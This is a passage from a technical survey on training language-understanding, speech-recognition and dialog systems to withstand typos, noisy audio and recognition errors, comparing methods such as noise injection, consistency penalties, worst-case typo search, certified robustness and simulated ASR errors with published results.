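| Virtual adversarial training | No | Roughly two extra passes to find and use r |

### Does the penalty help?

Sengupta and colleagues added logit pairing to their tuned mixture of injected noise. They also tried randomized splitting, a tokenizer method discussed later in this section. The table gives slot F1.

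| Training | ATIS, clean | ATIS, misspelled | SNIPS, clean | SNIPS, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean requests only | 94.5 | 86.5 | 97.0 | 91.2 |
| Randomized splitting only | 92.8 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 92.2 |
| Tuned mixture | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| Mixture and logit pairing | 94.2 | 92.8 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| Mixture and splitting | 93.8 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.0 |
| Mixture and both | 93.5 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 |

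Neither addition improved slot F1 in any column. Pairing appeared to lower it on misspelled ATIS requests, but this loss may not be real, because that run may have used the mixture with equal rates instead of the tuned one. Its slot F1 on capitalized ATIS requests was 84.2, close to the equal mixture's 85.3 and far below the tuned mixture's 94.9. The equal mixture scored 93.3 on misspellings, and pairing did not improve on that either. Intent accuracy hardly changed on SNIPS, where the tuned mixture had already recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

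Liu, Wang and colleagues instead used consistency as a replacement for labels on the noisy copies. Their LSTM trained on clean requests with labels, plus copies with random character errors that served one of three purposes:

| Use of the noisy copies | Clean F1 | Typos | Recognition errors | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 88.1 |
| Learning the labels (injection) | 96.0 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 87.8 |
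| Matching the label scores | 96.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Matching internal vectors | 95.9 | 71.9 | 83.1 | 89.2 |

Injection worked best on typos, recovering 38% of the lost F1. Score matching recovered 30% without any labels on misspelled requests, which would be useful to a developer with plenty of clean traffic and few annotations. Score matching did slightly better on paraphrases and recognition errors.

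The comparison may understate how well consistency training can work. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave every penalty a weight of 1 and noticed that the consistency penalties had less influence on training because they were much smaller than the ordinary loss. They suggest that careful weighting might improve the results.

A 2020 experiment at Amazon used a much larger weight and reached the opposite conclusion. Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, in *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, trained an intent classifier on pairs consisting of a human transcript X and the recognizer's version A. Their loss, modeled on virtual adversarial training, uses real recognition errors instead of a calculated change:

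$$L=\varepsilon_1\,\text{CE}(y;X)+\varepsilon_2\,\text{CE}(y;A)+\varepsilon_3\,\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid A)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid X)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which requires the label y. The table shows the relative change in F1 on a private set of Alexa requests, compared with training on human transcripts alone.

| Training | ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ | Human transcripts | Recognizer output |
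|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on both versions | 1, 1, 0 | 0% | +1.76% |
| Labels on recognizer output only | 0, 1, 0 | −3.76% | +1.41% |
| Labels on transcripts, plus the penalty | 1, 0, 40 | +0.88% | +4.41% |

The penalty helped two and a half times as much as labeled noisy copies did, and it also improved performance on correct transcripts. But it had a weight of 40, so the noisy versions also counted for far more in training than in the first row. Ruan and colleagues don't report results for labeled copies at a similar weight, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from consistency itself. On the public ATIS data, their method raised F1 on recognizer output from 96.4 to 96.9 or from 96.2 to 96.5, depending on the transcripts, but they give no ATIS score for labeled copies.

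The different weights could plausibly explain the conflicting results, as could the different noise and models. Sengupta and colleagues also added the penalty to a system that was already learning from labeled noisy copies, so the penalty had less room to improve it. A developer who tries consistency training should therefore test several weights and tune plain injection as thoroughly.

### Training on the worst typo

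Random typos are mostly harmless, so a model may learn little from many of them. Worst-case training looks for the typo that raises the loss most and trains on that one. If θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and N(x) for the permitted versions of a request, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is expensive. With 26 letters and the space bar, the flight request has about 1,800 versions that are one insertion, deletion or substitution away, and well over a million that are two away. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, shortened the search by working greedily:

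1. Try every permitted single edit, and stop if one changes the prediction to a wrong label.
2. If two edits are allowed, keep the edit that left the model least confident in the right answer.
3. Try every permitted edit to the remaining words.

This takes thousands of trials instead of millions. It can miss the worst pair of edits, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower than the measured one.

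Pruthi and colleagues attacked classifiers that label movie reviews as positive or negative. Their attacks could swap, drop or add letters, or replace a letter with one from a neighboring key, but only inside words of at least four letters and never in common function words.

| Classifier | No typos | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT trained with random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
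| BERT trained with harmful typos | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| LSTM that reads whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| LSTM that reads characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |

Editing one letter was enough to bring BERT's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Human readers still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 reviews that a classifier got wrong after an attack.

Training on harmful typos raised accuracy by only about one point against a single edit and lowered it against two. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly added typos that fooled the current model and trained it again. The model learned those examples but failed when the attack moved to other words. (A separate word recognizer in front of BERT worked much better, restoring accuracy to 75%.)

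This damage is compatible with the results on misspelled ATIS requests, where 15% of words contained errors and intent accuracy fell by 1.5 points, because those results measure average-case rather than worst-case accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the flight request's 1,800 one-edit versions wrong. A user who makes one of those edits at random has a 1% chance of getting the wrong answer, but an attacker who can try them all will always find one of the 18 harmful edits. If training cuts the harmful edits to nine, the user's risk halves, but the attacker still succeeds every time.

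Training on random typos can help ordinary users without stopping an attacker. Worst-case accuracy matters most when someone benefits from the model's mistakes, as spammers do when they misspell words to get past a filter.

### Perturbing vectors instead of letters

A cheaper method changes the word vectors and leaves the letters alone. The gradient g of the loss with respect to the vectors e gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a step of length ε in that direction,

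$$r=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad g=\nabla_e\,\ell(f(e),y),$$

approximates the worst small change. It takes one extra pass through the model instead of a trial for every typo. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a system from 2020 that used perturbations of this kind to recognize names, a task much like slot labeling.

The result isn't a typo, however, because a typo usually changes the number of pieces too. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Encodings* that this change in number also prevents researchers from using gradients to search for typos in BERT's input.

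In tests by Liu, Wang and colleagues, training with vector perturbations raised the LSTM's slot F1 on typos from 64.3 to 67.9, well below the 76.3 from injection. On paraphrases it did better, at 90.6 compared with 87.8, and F1 on clean requests rose by almost a point. With BERT, it raised F1 on typos only from 67.6 to 68.9.

Character errors and vector perturbations help with different kinds of noise, so combining them makes sense. Training with both raised the LSTM's slot F1 from 33.0 to 56.6 on SNIPS requests that had typos, synonyms and irrelevant text all at once. On Noise-SF, training with character errors recovered an average of 16% of the F1 lost to the five kinds of noise, erasing whole word vectors recovered 19%, and doing both recovered 27%. These results are better evidence for combining error injection with another method than the logit pairing results are, but the gains came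 from an LSTM with fixed word vectors. The individual methods helped BERT much less.

### Guarantees against every permitted edit

If one search finds no harmful typos, a better search may still find some. A certificate rules this out for a particular input by proving that no edit in a stated set can change the prediction.

Jones and colleagues obtain such proofs by limiting how many different inputs the model can receive. They group 100,000 common English words so that words which can turn into the same typo tend to share a group. Before classification, a program replaces each word with the most frequent member of its group. It assigns a typo to the group of the most frequent word the typo could have come from, and replaces a string that matches nothing with a blank. BERT is trained on the replaced text. Most typos of a word lead to the same replacement, so a sentence has few possible forms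 after replacement, and a program can test them all.

The guarantee covers one edit in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted versions. The results below are averages over six language-understanding tasks.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
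| BERT with grouped words | 76.1% | 71.3% (guaranteed) |

The attack figures for the first two systems come from a limited search, so the systems' worst-case accuracy is probably even lower. Grouping lowered accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points, a large loss for a system whose users make only occasional typos.

The method may do more harm in a booking system than it did on average in the tests. "Jan" and "Jun" differ by one inner letter. If they share a group, the model can't tell January from June. If they don't, some typo can move a request from one month to the other. Customer names and booking codes that aren't among the 100,000 words may become blanks. Jones and colleagues tested whole-sentence classification, which is much more like choosing an intent than extracting a date.

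Later certificates count edits directly. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate a limit G on how much one inserted, deleted or substituted character can change the lead of the winning label over another. If the lead is m, the prediction is safe against

$$k=\lfloor m/G\rfloor$$

edits, taking the smallest k over all the other labels. With a lead of 2.5 and G = 1, no two edits can overturn the answer. One pass through the model is enough to compute this, about 0.01 seconds on a set of news stories, compared with 29 seconds for trying every single edit.

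Ordinary training leaves G too large to certify anything, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues scale each layer to keep G at or below 1. On movie reviews, this lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6%. On the news stories, the classifier got 74.8% right, and the method certified correct answers for 38.8% against one edit and 13.9% against two. Testing every possible one-edit change showed that 62.1% were safe against one edit, so the method failed to certify more than a third of the safe stories. Short texts were harder to certify. The certified stories averaged 259 characters and the others 228, and the flight request has only 34. The method works for convolutional networks that read single characters, not for BERT or current language models.

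Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, can certify a transformer because their method only needs its predictions. It deletes each word with probability p, classifies thousands of such fragments, and takes a vote. If the winning label has at least a share μ₁ of the vote and the runner-up at most μ₂, the answer is safe against any

$$r=\Big\lfloor\log_p\frac{2+\mu_2-\mu_1}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

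inserted, deleted or substituted words. The certificate is statistical, with 95% confidence in their tests. At p = 80%, shares of 95% and 5% certify two edits, and even a unanimous vote can't certify more than three. If an attacker could only insert words, the same 95% vote would certify ten. Substitutions are the worst case, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, because they lower the guaranteed score of the winner and raise the possible score of the runner-up at the same time.

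Clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 5.2 points, much less than with the other certificates. But the texts were long, averaging 38 to 385 words. Deleting 80% of the flight request leaves fewer than two of its eight words on average, and "San", "Jose" and "NYC" appear together in less than 1% of fragments. Voting might still identify the intent, but it could hardly recover the route. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adjustable, which may help with texts of different lengths.

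A robustness guarantee depends on which kinds of edits it covers, as well as how many. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against a limited number of token replacements, but not against insertions or deletions. A stray space that turns "airtag" into "air tag" adds a word, so such a guarantee doesn't cover it, however many replacements it allows.

### Randomized splitting

The remaining approach changes how the tokenizer splits text into pieces. Randomized splitting, which Kudo proposed for machine translation in 2018, varies how correctly spelled words are divided during training. This trains the model on small pieces before any typo produces them.

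Sengupta and colleagues' version for BERT sometimes cuts a word in two before the tokenizer processes it. Each possible cut is a quarter as likely as leaving the word whole, so "fly" stays whole two thirds of the time, becomes "f" + "ly" one sixth of the time, and becomes "fl" + "y" one sixth of the time. If the same rule applies to longer words, "flight" stays whole 44% of the time, and the method cuts about a third of the words in the flight request on average.

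Used alone, the method raised slot F1 on misspelled ATIS requests from 86.5 to 92.7, recovering most of the loss, though the model never trained on a misspelled word. It also raised intent accuracy on requests with synonyms from 76.8% to 87.8%, perhaps because the classifier could no longer rely on "flight" always being one piece. But it lowered slot F1 on clean requests by 1.7 points on ATIS and 3.1 on SNIPS, possibly because it split too many words. On misspelled SNIPS requests it gained only 1 point. Training on injected misspellings gained 3.7 points and lowered the score on clean requests by 0.4.

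Splitting was slightly more useful for intents when added to the tuned mixture. On abbreviated ATIS requests, intent accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.6%, a difference of about two requests out of 99, while slot F1 fell from 92.0 to 90.9. A developer who already injects typos therefore has little reason to add this form of splitting, but one who has no typo generator for a language could use it as a substitute.

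### Characters, bytes and patches

A tokenizer magnifies small errors. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared character edits with whole-word edits at the same noise rate. Character edits changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word edits did with every tokenizer tested, including those of the Qwen2.5 and Llama language models.

Smaller units reduce this effect. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that split them into smaller pieces. *KOMBO* (2026) tested Korean models on whether one sentence follows from another while raising the typo rate from 0% to 40%. Accuracy declined gradually in models that read characters or jamo, but models with larger subword units were highly vulnerable.

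These results are compatible with those of Pruthi and colleagues, whose character-level classifier was one of the easiest to fool, because these concern the average case and theirs the worst case. With small units, a random typo leaves most of the input intact. But every typo gives a character-level model a distinct input, so an attacker has many to try. A word-level model gives most typos of "beautiful" the same "unknown" vector, which leaves the attacker few options.

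Byte-level models have no learned vocabulary. They read text as bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store it, with one byte per unaccented English letter or space, so a substituted letter changes exactly one unit. This makes the input longer. The flight request becomes 34 units instead of about eight, and a standard transformer, which compares every unit with every other, makes about 18 times as many comparisons. Patch-level models reduce the computation by grouping neighboring bytes into patches and running the largest part of the network once per patch. A typo can still alter a patch or shift its boundaries, but the model computes the patch's vector from its bytes, so a misspelled word may keep a vector close to the original.

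To isolate the benefit of building vectors from bytes, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares two language models with the same GPT-2 tokenizer, so a typo breaks a word into the same pieces in both. One model learns an arbitrary vector for each piece. The other builds the vector from the piece's bytes, which gives similarly spelled pieces similar vectors. On 110 pairs of prompts with and without a typo, the byte-based model's predictions were more stable on every overall measure. However, the models had only 124 million parameters, and both failed on some prompts where the typo was severe and they lacked the knowledge to recover.

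None of these tokenizer experiments tested slot filling or tool calls, where an agent must output the value the user intended, not just keep its prediction stable. For example, a character-level model can process every letter of "Lndscape" and still copy the misspelling into a search query.

Changing the tokenizer is also much harder than injecting noise. A developer can add typos to an existing model's training data in an afternoon, but a model with a new tokenizer usually needs pretraining from scratch, or at least extensive retraining. Noise injection can make up for some of the tokenizer's weakness. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, training with character noise reduced the shift that this noise caused in a model's output from 0.30 to 0.17. Training with word noise reduced that shift by the same amount.

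## Training with noisy audio and simulated recognition errors

Training on injected typos helps a text model handle typing errors, but it does little to help a spoken system handle background noise. To prepare a spoken system for noise, developers can degrade the recordings that train a recognizer or speech LLM, put recognition errors into the transcripts that train a text model, or corrupt the simulated conversations that train a dialog policy. The gains depend mostly on how closely the simulated noise matches what the system later receives, and on how much of the answer can still be recovered from the noisy input.

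### Degraded recordings with unchanged transcripts

Multi-condition training means training one recognizer on speech from several acoustic conditions. *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the simplest version, in which the training set combines recordings from the original condition and the target condition. A developer who cares only about the target condition can drop the original recordings. The method suits large neural networks, which can model several conditions at once, but training time grows in proportion to the data, and the method requires transcribed speech from both conditions.

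Lippmann, Martin and Paul introduced the idea in 1987 under the name multi-style training, for a recognizer of single words. They had people say the training words in several styles, such as fast and loud, so their method covered changes in the voice like the Lombard effect. *Multi-style Training for South African Call Centre Audio* (2022) still uses the older name.

Adding noise artificially avoids the cost of transcribing noisy speech, because the words in a recording stay the same. For a system that takes calls, the procedure is the same as for injected typos, except that these steps replace the misspelling of selected examples:

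1. Convolve the speech with a randomly chosen room response.
2. Draw a noise recording and an SNR, and mix in the noise at that level.
3. Apply a random phone channel: narrow the frequency band, run the audio through a real codec, and drop frames in bursts.
4. Convert the audio back to the model's sampling rate and blank out small parts of it.

The model learns to produce the original transcript or, if it is a speech LLM, perhaps a tool call. Steps 1 to 3 follow the order of a real call because a phone codec distorts background sounds along with the voice, and noise added after the codec would lack that distortion.

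Researchers choose quite different noise levels. *Towards noise-robust speech inversion through multi-task learning with speech enhancement* (2026), which estimates tongue and lip movements from sound, makes babble by overlapping 5 to 20 speakers and mixes it in at 0 to 10 dB. Its test noise comes from other collections and is mixed in at levels down to −5 dB. Using separate test noise is sensible because a network can learn to ignore the noise recordings it trained on without learning to ignore noise in general.

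*Optimal Transport-based Semantic Alignment for LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) trains a recognizer that combines a language model with sound and video of the speaker's face. Adding babble to 75% of the training clips, at −5 to 20 dB, greatly lowered WER at 0 and −5 dB and made no significant difference on clean speech. Four ways of combining sound and video worked about equally well after clean training, but one was clearly better after noisy training. A developer who chooses a design using clean training data may therefore miss the one that copes best with noise.

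Adding more kinds of degradation doesn't always help. *DASH* (2026) uses an audio version of consistency training, in which an encoder learns from a clean and a degraded view of the same recording. Blanking out parts of the audio and adding noise at 5 to 15 dB gave the best results overall, and adding room echo as well made the results slightly worse. The paper attributes this to overly strong corruption blurring the differences between speech sounds. But its tests used audiobook recordings without extra noise or echo, so they are weak evidence about users speaking to a device from across the room.

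### Masking parts of the spectrogram

SpecAugment needs no noise recordings. It works on a log mel spectrogram, a grid of numbers that shows how much energy the sound has in each frequency channel at each moment. Suppose the grid has τ time steps and ν channels. *SpecAugment* (2019) defines three operations:

- Frequency masking draws a width f between 0 and F and a starting channel f₀, then blanks channels f₀ to f₀ + f.
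- Time masking draws a duration t between 0 and T and a starting step t₀, then blanks steps t₀ to t₀ + t. A mask can't exceed a fixed share of the recording.
- Time warping stretches one part of the recording and squeezes another.

If a time step lasts 10 milliseconds and T is 40, a time mask removes 0.2 seconds on average, about one syllable. Ignoring overlaps, two such masks remove about 13% of a three-second request but 40% of a one-second "Cancel it". *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (2019) notes that a fixed number of masks can be too severe for short recordings and too weak for long ones. One of its remedies is to use more masks for longer recordings, up to 20.

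Time masks loosely resemble lost packets, and frequency masks resemble a missing part of the phone band. Masks add no sound, so they can't train a recognizer to ignore a second voice. Masking can also remove all the audio evidence for a word in the training transcript. If a mask covers "fifth" in "May fifth", the model still has to produce "fifth". A little of this encourages the model to use context, but a lot of it may encourage the model to invent words, as recognizers already do in heavy noise.

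### How much phone audio to mix in

The most detailed recent evidence on how much phone noise to use in training comes from a task other than dialog. In *Where Words Begin and End*, Zolkepli (2026) trained versions of Whisper to mark when each word of a known transcript starts and stops, so the results measure timing errors in milliseconds, not wrong words or failed requests. Zolkepli varied the share of training clips that passed through one of six simulated phone conditions and added white noise to half of those clips. Each condition narrowed the frequency band, and five also applied a codec.

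| Training clips degraded | Clean speech | The six phone conditions | Two codecs kept out of training | Real landline calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 ms | 17.1 ms | 17.6 ms | 24.5 ms |
| 25% | 12.4 ms | 11.2 ms | 12.3 ms | 23.3 ms |
| 50% | 12.5 ms | 11.2 ms | 12.2 ms | 23.2 ms |
| 75% | 12.6 ms | 11.0 ms | 12.1 ms | 23.0 ms |
| 100% | 13.0 ms | 11.1 ms | 12.1 ms | 23.0 ms |

(The clean column averages six test sets. The next two columns use read sentences.)

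Degrading a quarter of the clips gave nearly all the benefit, and results on clean speech did not measurably worsen until Zolkepli degraded every clip. The last two rows each come from a single training run. Repeated runs at 50% differed by much less than the half-millisecond loss in the last row, so that loss is probably real. Keeping some clean clips seems to guard against it while giving up little of the benefit.

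Most of the benefit carried over to two codecs that the model had never trained on, probably because all the codecs share the narrow phone band, which caused most of the damage. The largest remaining error came from one of these two, AMR-NB, the narrowband codec of mobile networks. It was 12.9 ms, compared with 10.5 ms for clean versions of the same sentences. Adding AMR-NB to the training data only reduced the error to 12.6 ms, so the lack of training on this codec explains little of what remained. The most likely cause is information that the codec discards, which training can't restore for a dialog system either.

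The gain was much smaller on real calls (1.3 ms) than in simulation (about 6 ms). One reason may be that every version of the training data already contained about two hours of real landline speech. Another may be that the six conditions are too simple. Zolkepli compared simulated phone audio with recordings from a real call center and found that the six conditions removed low frequencies that the real calls contained. A more elaborate call-center simulator matched the real spectrum better.

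Each model did better on the kind of degradation it was trained on. On test sentences degraded by the call-center simulator, the model trained with that simulator had an error of 13.4 ms, compared with 16.4 ms for the model trained on the six conditions. On the codecs, the model trained on the six conditions did better, with an error of 11.3 ms compared with 11.8 ms. The two models also started from different versions of Whisper, so the simulators may not explain the whole difference. Measuring the frequency range and noise level of one's own calls before building a simulator takes little work compared with training on the wrong one.

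Marilign and colleagues measured how training on simulated phone audio affects word errors. They continued training the Amharic recognizer that had done best in their benchmark, degrading either 10% or 40% of the recordings. They drew new settings for each recording to keep the model from adapting to one particular fault. In the severe version, they limited the audio to a band with a lower edge between 300 and 600 Hz and an upper edge between 2,000 and 2,800 Hz. They also removed or weakened the sound in one to five stretches of 20 to 400 milliseconds.

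The best training setup combined 10% augmentation with a larger training set of 1,115 hours. It cut WER on simulated 2G calls with packet loss from 79.4% to 60.7%. More data alone helped more than augmentation alone. However, WER rose from 23.2% to 25.8% on read speech of the kind the original model handled best, though the new mix of training data may have caused this rather than the noise.

A recognizer that gets 61% of words wrong is still too inaccurate for a booking system. The training and test noise also came from closely related simulations, which probably makes the result look better than it should. OmniASR-CTC-7B, a much larger multilingual recognizer, already had a WER of 68.0% on the same calls without this training.

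### Very large corpora

OpenAI instead trained the first versions of Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech that came with transcripts on the internet, about 600 times as much as Marilign and colleagues had. A collection that large contains recordings with many rooms, microphones, accents and background sounds, without anybody having to simulate them. It also includes natural combinations, such as people raising their voices in a noisy street. But the developer doesn't control the mixture, and recordings that people rarely publish with transcripts, such as bad mobile calls to a bank, may still be rare in it.

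Whisper's high error rates with several people talking nearby are evidence that varied training data alone doesn't solve the problem. Later training can also leave gaps. Zolkepli's models started from a version of Whisper that had already trained on call-center speech, but when they were trained further without simulated phone audio, their timing errors rose by about 65% when clean sentences passed through the phone conditions. A robust speech model that learns a new task from mostly clean recordings may therefore not be robust on that task.

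### Speech LLMs and other people's voices

For a speech LLM, noise training can begin with the tokenizer that turns sound into discrete units. *StableToken* (2025) trains such a tokenizer with recorded noises from 40 categories and holds out 10 other categories for testing. The recorded noise in its tests is 16 dB below the speech, and all noise is deliberately kept too weak to obscure the words. Tokens that stay stable under those conditions would help in a quiet office, but the tests give little evidence of how the tokenizer would handle babble that is as loud as the speech or only 5 dB below it.

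When a second person speaks near the microphone, the recognizer may get every word right and the assistant may still act on the wrong person's words. Suppose a user says "Book the morning flight" and a colleague adds "No, the evening one". Without speaker labels, the transcript reads as if the user had changed her mind. In *Still Between Us*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a speech LLM, on about 80,000 synthetic clips of such interruptions. The target answers took useful remarks into account and ignored irrelevant ones.

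| Added training data | Interruptions handled as intended | One speaker mistaken for two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 12% |
| Interruptions | 82% | 86% |
| Interruptions and ordinary requests | 82% | 67% |
| The same plus one-voice copies | 83% | 16% |

The results in the second row are good except in the last column. The model had learned to recognize wording that sounds like an interruption, so it treated users who corrected themselves as two people. Ordinary requests only partly fixed this. The one-voice copies worked because they contained exactly the same words as some of the interruptions but were spoken by the user alone, so the model could tell the two apart only by voice.

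Training on interruptions alone also damaged other abilities, lowering accuracy on a set of science questions from 80% to 67%. Adding ordinary requests to the training restored it. Telling the original model in the prompt to expect a second speaker raised its score on interruptions only from 24% to 37%. On 100 recordings of real people, the full training raised the score from 17% to 60%, compared with the 83% it reached on synthetic voices. Another language model did the scoring, and Lee and colleagues chose the "intended" behavior, so the scores partly measure how well the model learned their preferences.

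The same problem can arise in ordinary noise training. If a developer adds babble only to cancellation requests, the model can learn to associate babble with "cancel". Sampling the noise independently of the request and its label prevents this.

### Simulated recognition errors in transcripts

A developer may be unable to retrain the recognizer in a cascade, for instance because another company runs it, but can still train the text model on faulty transcripts. The best source of these is the recognizer's own output on recorded requests, paired with the right answers. Many training sets, though, began as written text and have no recordings.

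Wang, Fazel-Zarandi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, used a confusion matrix to simulate the missing errors. It requires a collection of recordings, possibly from another domain, with both correct and automatic transcripts. A program aligns the two versions and counts how often the recognizer turned each word or short phrase u into v. To corrupt a new request, the simulator cuts it into words and phrases and replaces each one at random with probability

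$$P(v\mid u)=\frac{N(u\to v)}{\sum_{v'}N(u\to v')}$$

The options include u itself, which represents correct recognition. Counting phrases as well as words lets the simulator produce errors that cross word boundaries.

The simulator can also imitate a better or worse recognizer. If w is the original WER of the whole collection and w* the desired one, the error rate e of each word changes to e*, where

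$$\frac{1-e^*}{1-e}=\frac{1-w^*}{1-w}$$

Lowering the overall WER from 27.9% to 15% multiplies each word's chance of being recognized correctly by 0.85/0.721 ≈ 1.18. A word's error rate falls from 40% to about 29%, or from 20% to about 6%, so words that were harder to recognize remain harder. An error rate of 10% would fall below zero, so the program has to set it to zero, and the resulting overall WER only approximates the target.

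Wang and colleagues tested the method on DSTC2, a public set of spoken restaurant requests. The recognizer had a WER of 27.9% on this set and transcribed 45% of the test requests without error. The task was to assign one or more of 25 labels to each request, such as asking for an address or stating a type of food. Accuracy here is the number of correct labels divided by the total number of correct, wrongly added and missed labels. The small network in the table is an LSTM with fixed word vectors.

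| Training text | BERT, recognizer output | BERT, correct text | Small network, recognizer output | Small network, correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text only | 80.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% | 87.7% |
| Plus random wrong words | 80.8% | 96.4% | 77.0% | 87.1% |
| Plus simulated errors | 81.1% | 97.2% | 80.8% | 94.3% |
| Plus real recognizer output | 83.0% | 96.9% | 79.4% | 89.7% |
| Plus real output and simulated errors | 83.2% | 96.8% | 81.7% | 94.2% |

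Recognition errors lowered the BERT model's accuracy by 16 points. Training on simulated errors recovered 0.3 points, which may be chance, while training on real recognizer output recovered 2.3. The simulator did poorly because its confusion matrix came from 10,000 recordings about films, tickets and restaurants, which contained only 43% of the distinct words in DSTC2. When Wang and colleagues built the matrix from DSTC2's own recordings, accuracy reached 82.9%, almost as high as with the real output. So simulated errors can work nearly as well as real ones, but only if the confusion matrix covers the words that the system's users say.

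Simulated errors helped the small network much more, raising its accuracy by 3.9 points on recognizer output. Because they also raised its accuracy on correct text, by 6.6 points, much of the benefit was unrelated to recognition errors. The simulated copies gave a weak model more varied examples. The same explanation fits the paper's largest gains, which come from tiny training sets. With 1% of the data, about 109 requests, simulated errors raised BERT's accuracy by 21 points on recognizer output and 20 on correct text.

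Even training on real recognition errors recovered little accuracy, probably because most of the BERT model's mistakes could not be corrected from the transcript alone, whatever the training. More than 90% of its mistakes were the same under four different training recipes. In 54% of these shared mistakes, the transcript and the true request had no word in common, as when the recognizer turned "Danish" into "the address". In another 32%, the meaning had changed, as when "no Italian food" became "would like Italian food". Together, these two groups make up over three quarters of all the model's mistakes.

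Developers can simulate recognition errors without a matching confusion matrix. They synthesize each written request in several voices, add room echo and noise, run the result through the recognizer that the system will use, and pair the transcript with the original answer. Liu, Takanobu and colleagues used the basic method in 2020 to build their test of recognition errors. Unlike a confusion matrix, this method can produce errors on customer names and products that no earlier caller mentioned. However, synthetic voices are usually clear and even, so the recognizer may make fewer or different mistakes than it does with callers.

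A developer can also give a language model a request and ask for a plausible mishearing. This takes no audio, and the model can use its knowledge of which words sound alike. But its guesses may not resemble the mistakes of a particular recognizer, and language models sometimes correct errors they are supposed to produce. *AgentRobustBench* found this with typos. A few hundred real transcripts are enough for a rough check of the overall WER and the mix of errors. In DSTC2, 59% of errors were substitutions, 25% deletions and 16% insertions, so a generator that only swaps similar-sounding words would leave out the deletions and insertions.

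### Training on several hypotheses

A recognizer usually considers many transcripts before it outputs one. Passing on the alternatives can make an otherwise unrecoverable error recoverable. If the best transcript has "fifty" and the next best has "fifteen", a model that knows the restaurant seats 30 can choose the second. Developers can pass on the alternatives in three forms:

- An n-best list contains the n most probable complete transcripts.
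- A word confusion network gives the possible words at each position, with their probabilities.
- A lattice is a graph in which every path is a possible transcript.

The forms preserve different information. Suppose the caller said either "San Jose" or "Santa Fe". A confusion network lists "San" and "Santa" at one position and "Jose" and "Fe" at the next, which also allows "San Fe". A lattice keeps the two names on separate paths. But a confusion network is easier to feed into a text model. One simple method replaces the vector for the word at position i with an average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

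$$\bar e_i=\sum_w P_i(w)\,e(w)$$

If the recognizer assigns 60% to "fifty" and 40% to "fifteen", the model receives a vector between the vectors for the two words. It must be trained on such mixtures to learn what they mean. The developer runs the recognizer over the training recordings, saves the alternatives, and pairs them with the right answers. A language model needs no special input layer for an n-best list because the transcripts can go into its prompt, though this makes the input longer.

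In terms of mutual information, the alternatives H lie between the audio A and the single transcript T, provided that they include T and mark it as the best:

$$I(A;Y)\ge I(H;Y)\ge I(T;Y)$$

The recognizer's alternative transcriptions can't hurt in principle, but they help only if the right word is among them. That is likely when "fifteen" is confused with "fifty" in mild noise, but much less likely when the recognizer has turned "Danish" into "the address" or missed a word altogether. Wang and colleagues point out that the method often requires changes to the dialog model and that the recognizer has to supply the alternatives during live use. Training on simulated errors requires neither of these and adds no delay.

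Zolkepli's timing models receive the audio as well as the transcript, so they can learn to rely less on a faulty transcript. When 20% of the words were deleted, replaced or followed by an invented word, the average timing error on the remaining words of English sentences read aloud was 34.9 ms. Training with such errors in 10% of the words lowered it to 28.5 ms. A version that also read each word before timing it, and that trained on call-center noise, had an error of 10.9 ms, almost as low as with perfect transcripts. The errors were random rather than misheard words, and the models timed words rather than carrying out a dialog task, but the experiment suggests that noisy transcripts are most useful in training when the model also has other evidence.

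### Training the dialog policy

When neither the recognizer nor the language-understanding model can recover a value, the policy can still avoid a wrong booking by checking with the user. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, used a simulator for booking film tickets to train a policy to handle errors. The simulated user has a goal, such as two tickets for a certain film in Seattle tomorrow evening, and reveals it piece by piece. An error model corrupts what the user meant before it reaches the agent. It can replace the intent, delete a slot, change a slot's value, or replace both the slot and its value.

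The agent learns by reinforcement learning. A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in dialog state s. After each turn, training moves the estimate toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where r is the reward for that turn, s′ the next state, and γ a discount on later rewards. Li and colleagues started from conversations by a rule-based agent, then simulated 100 new conversations per round.

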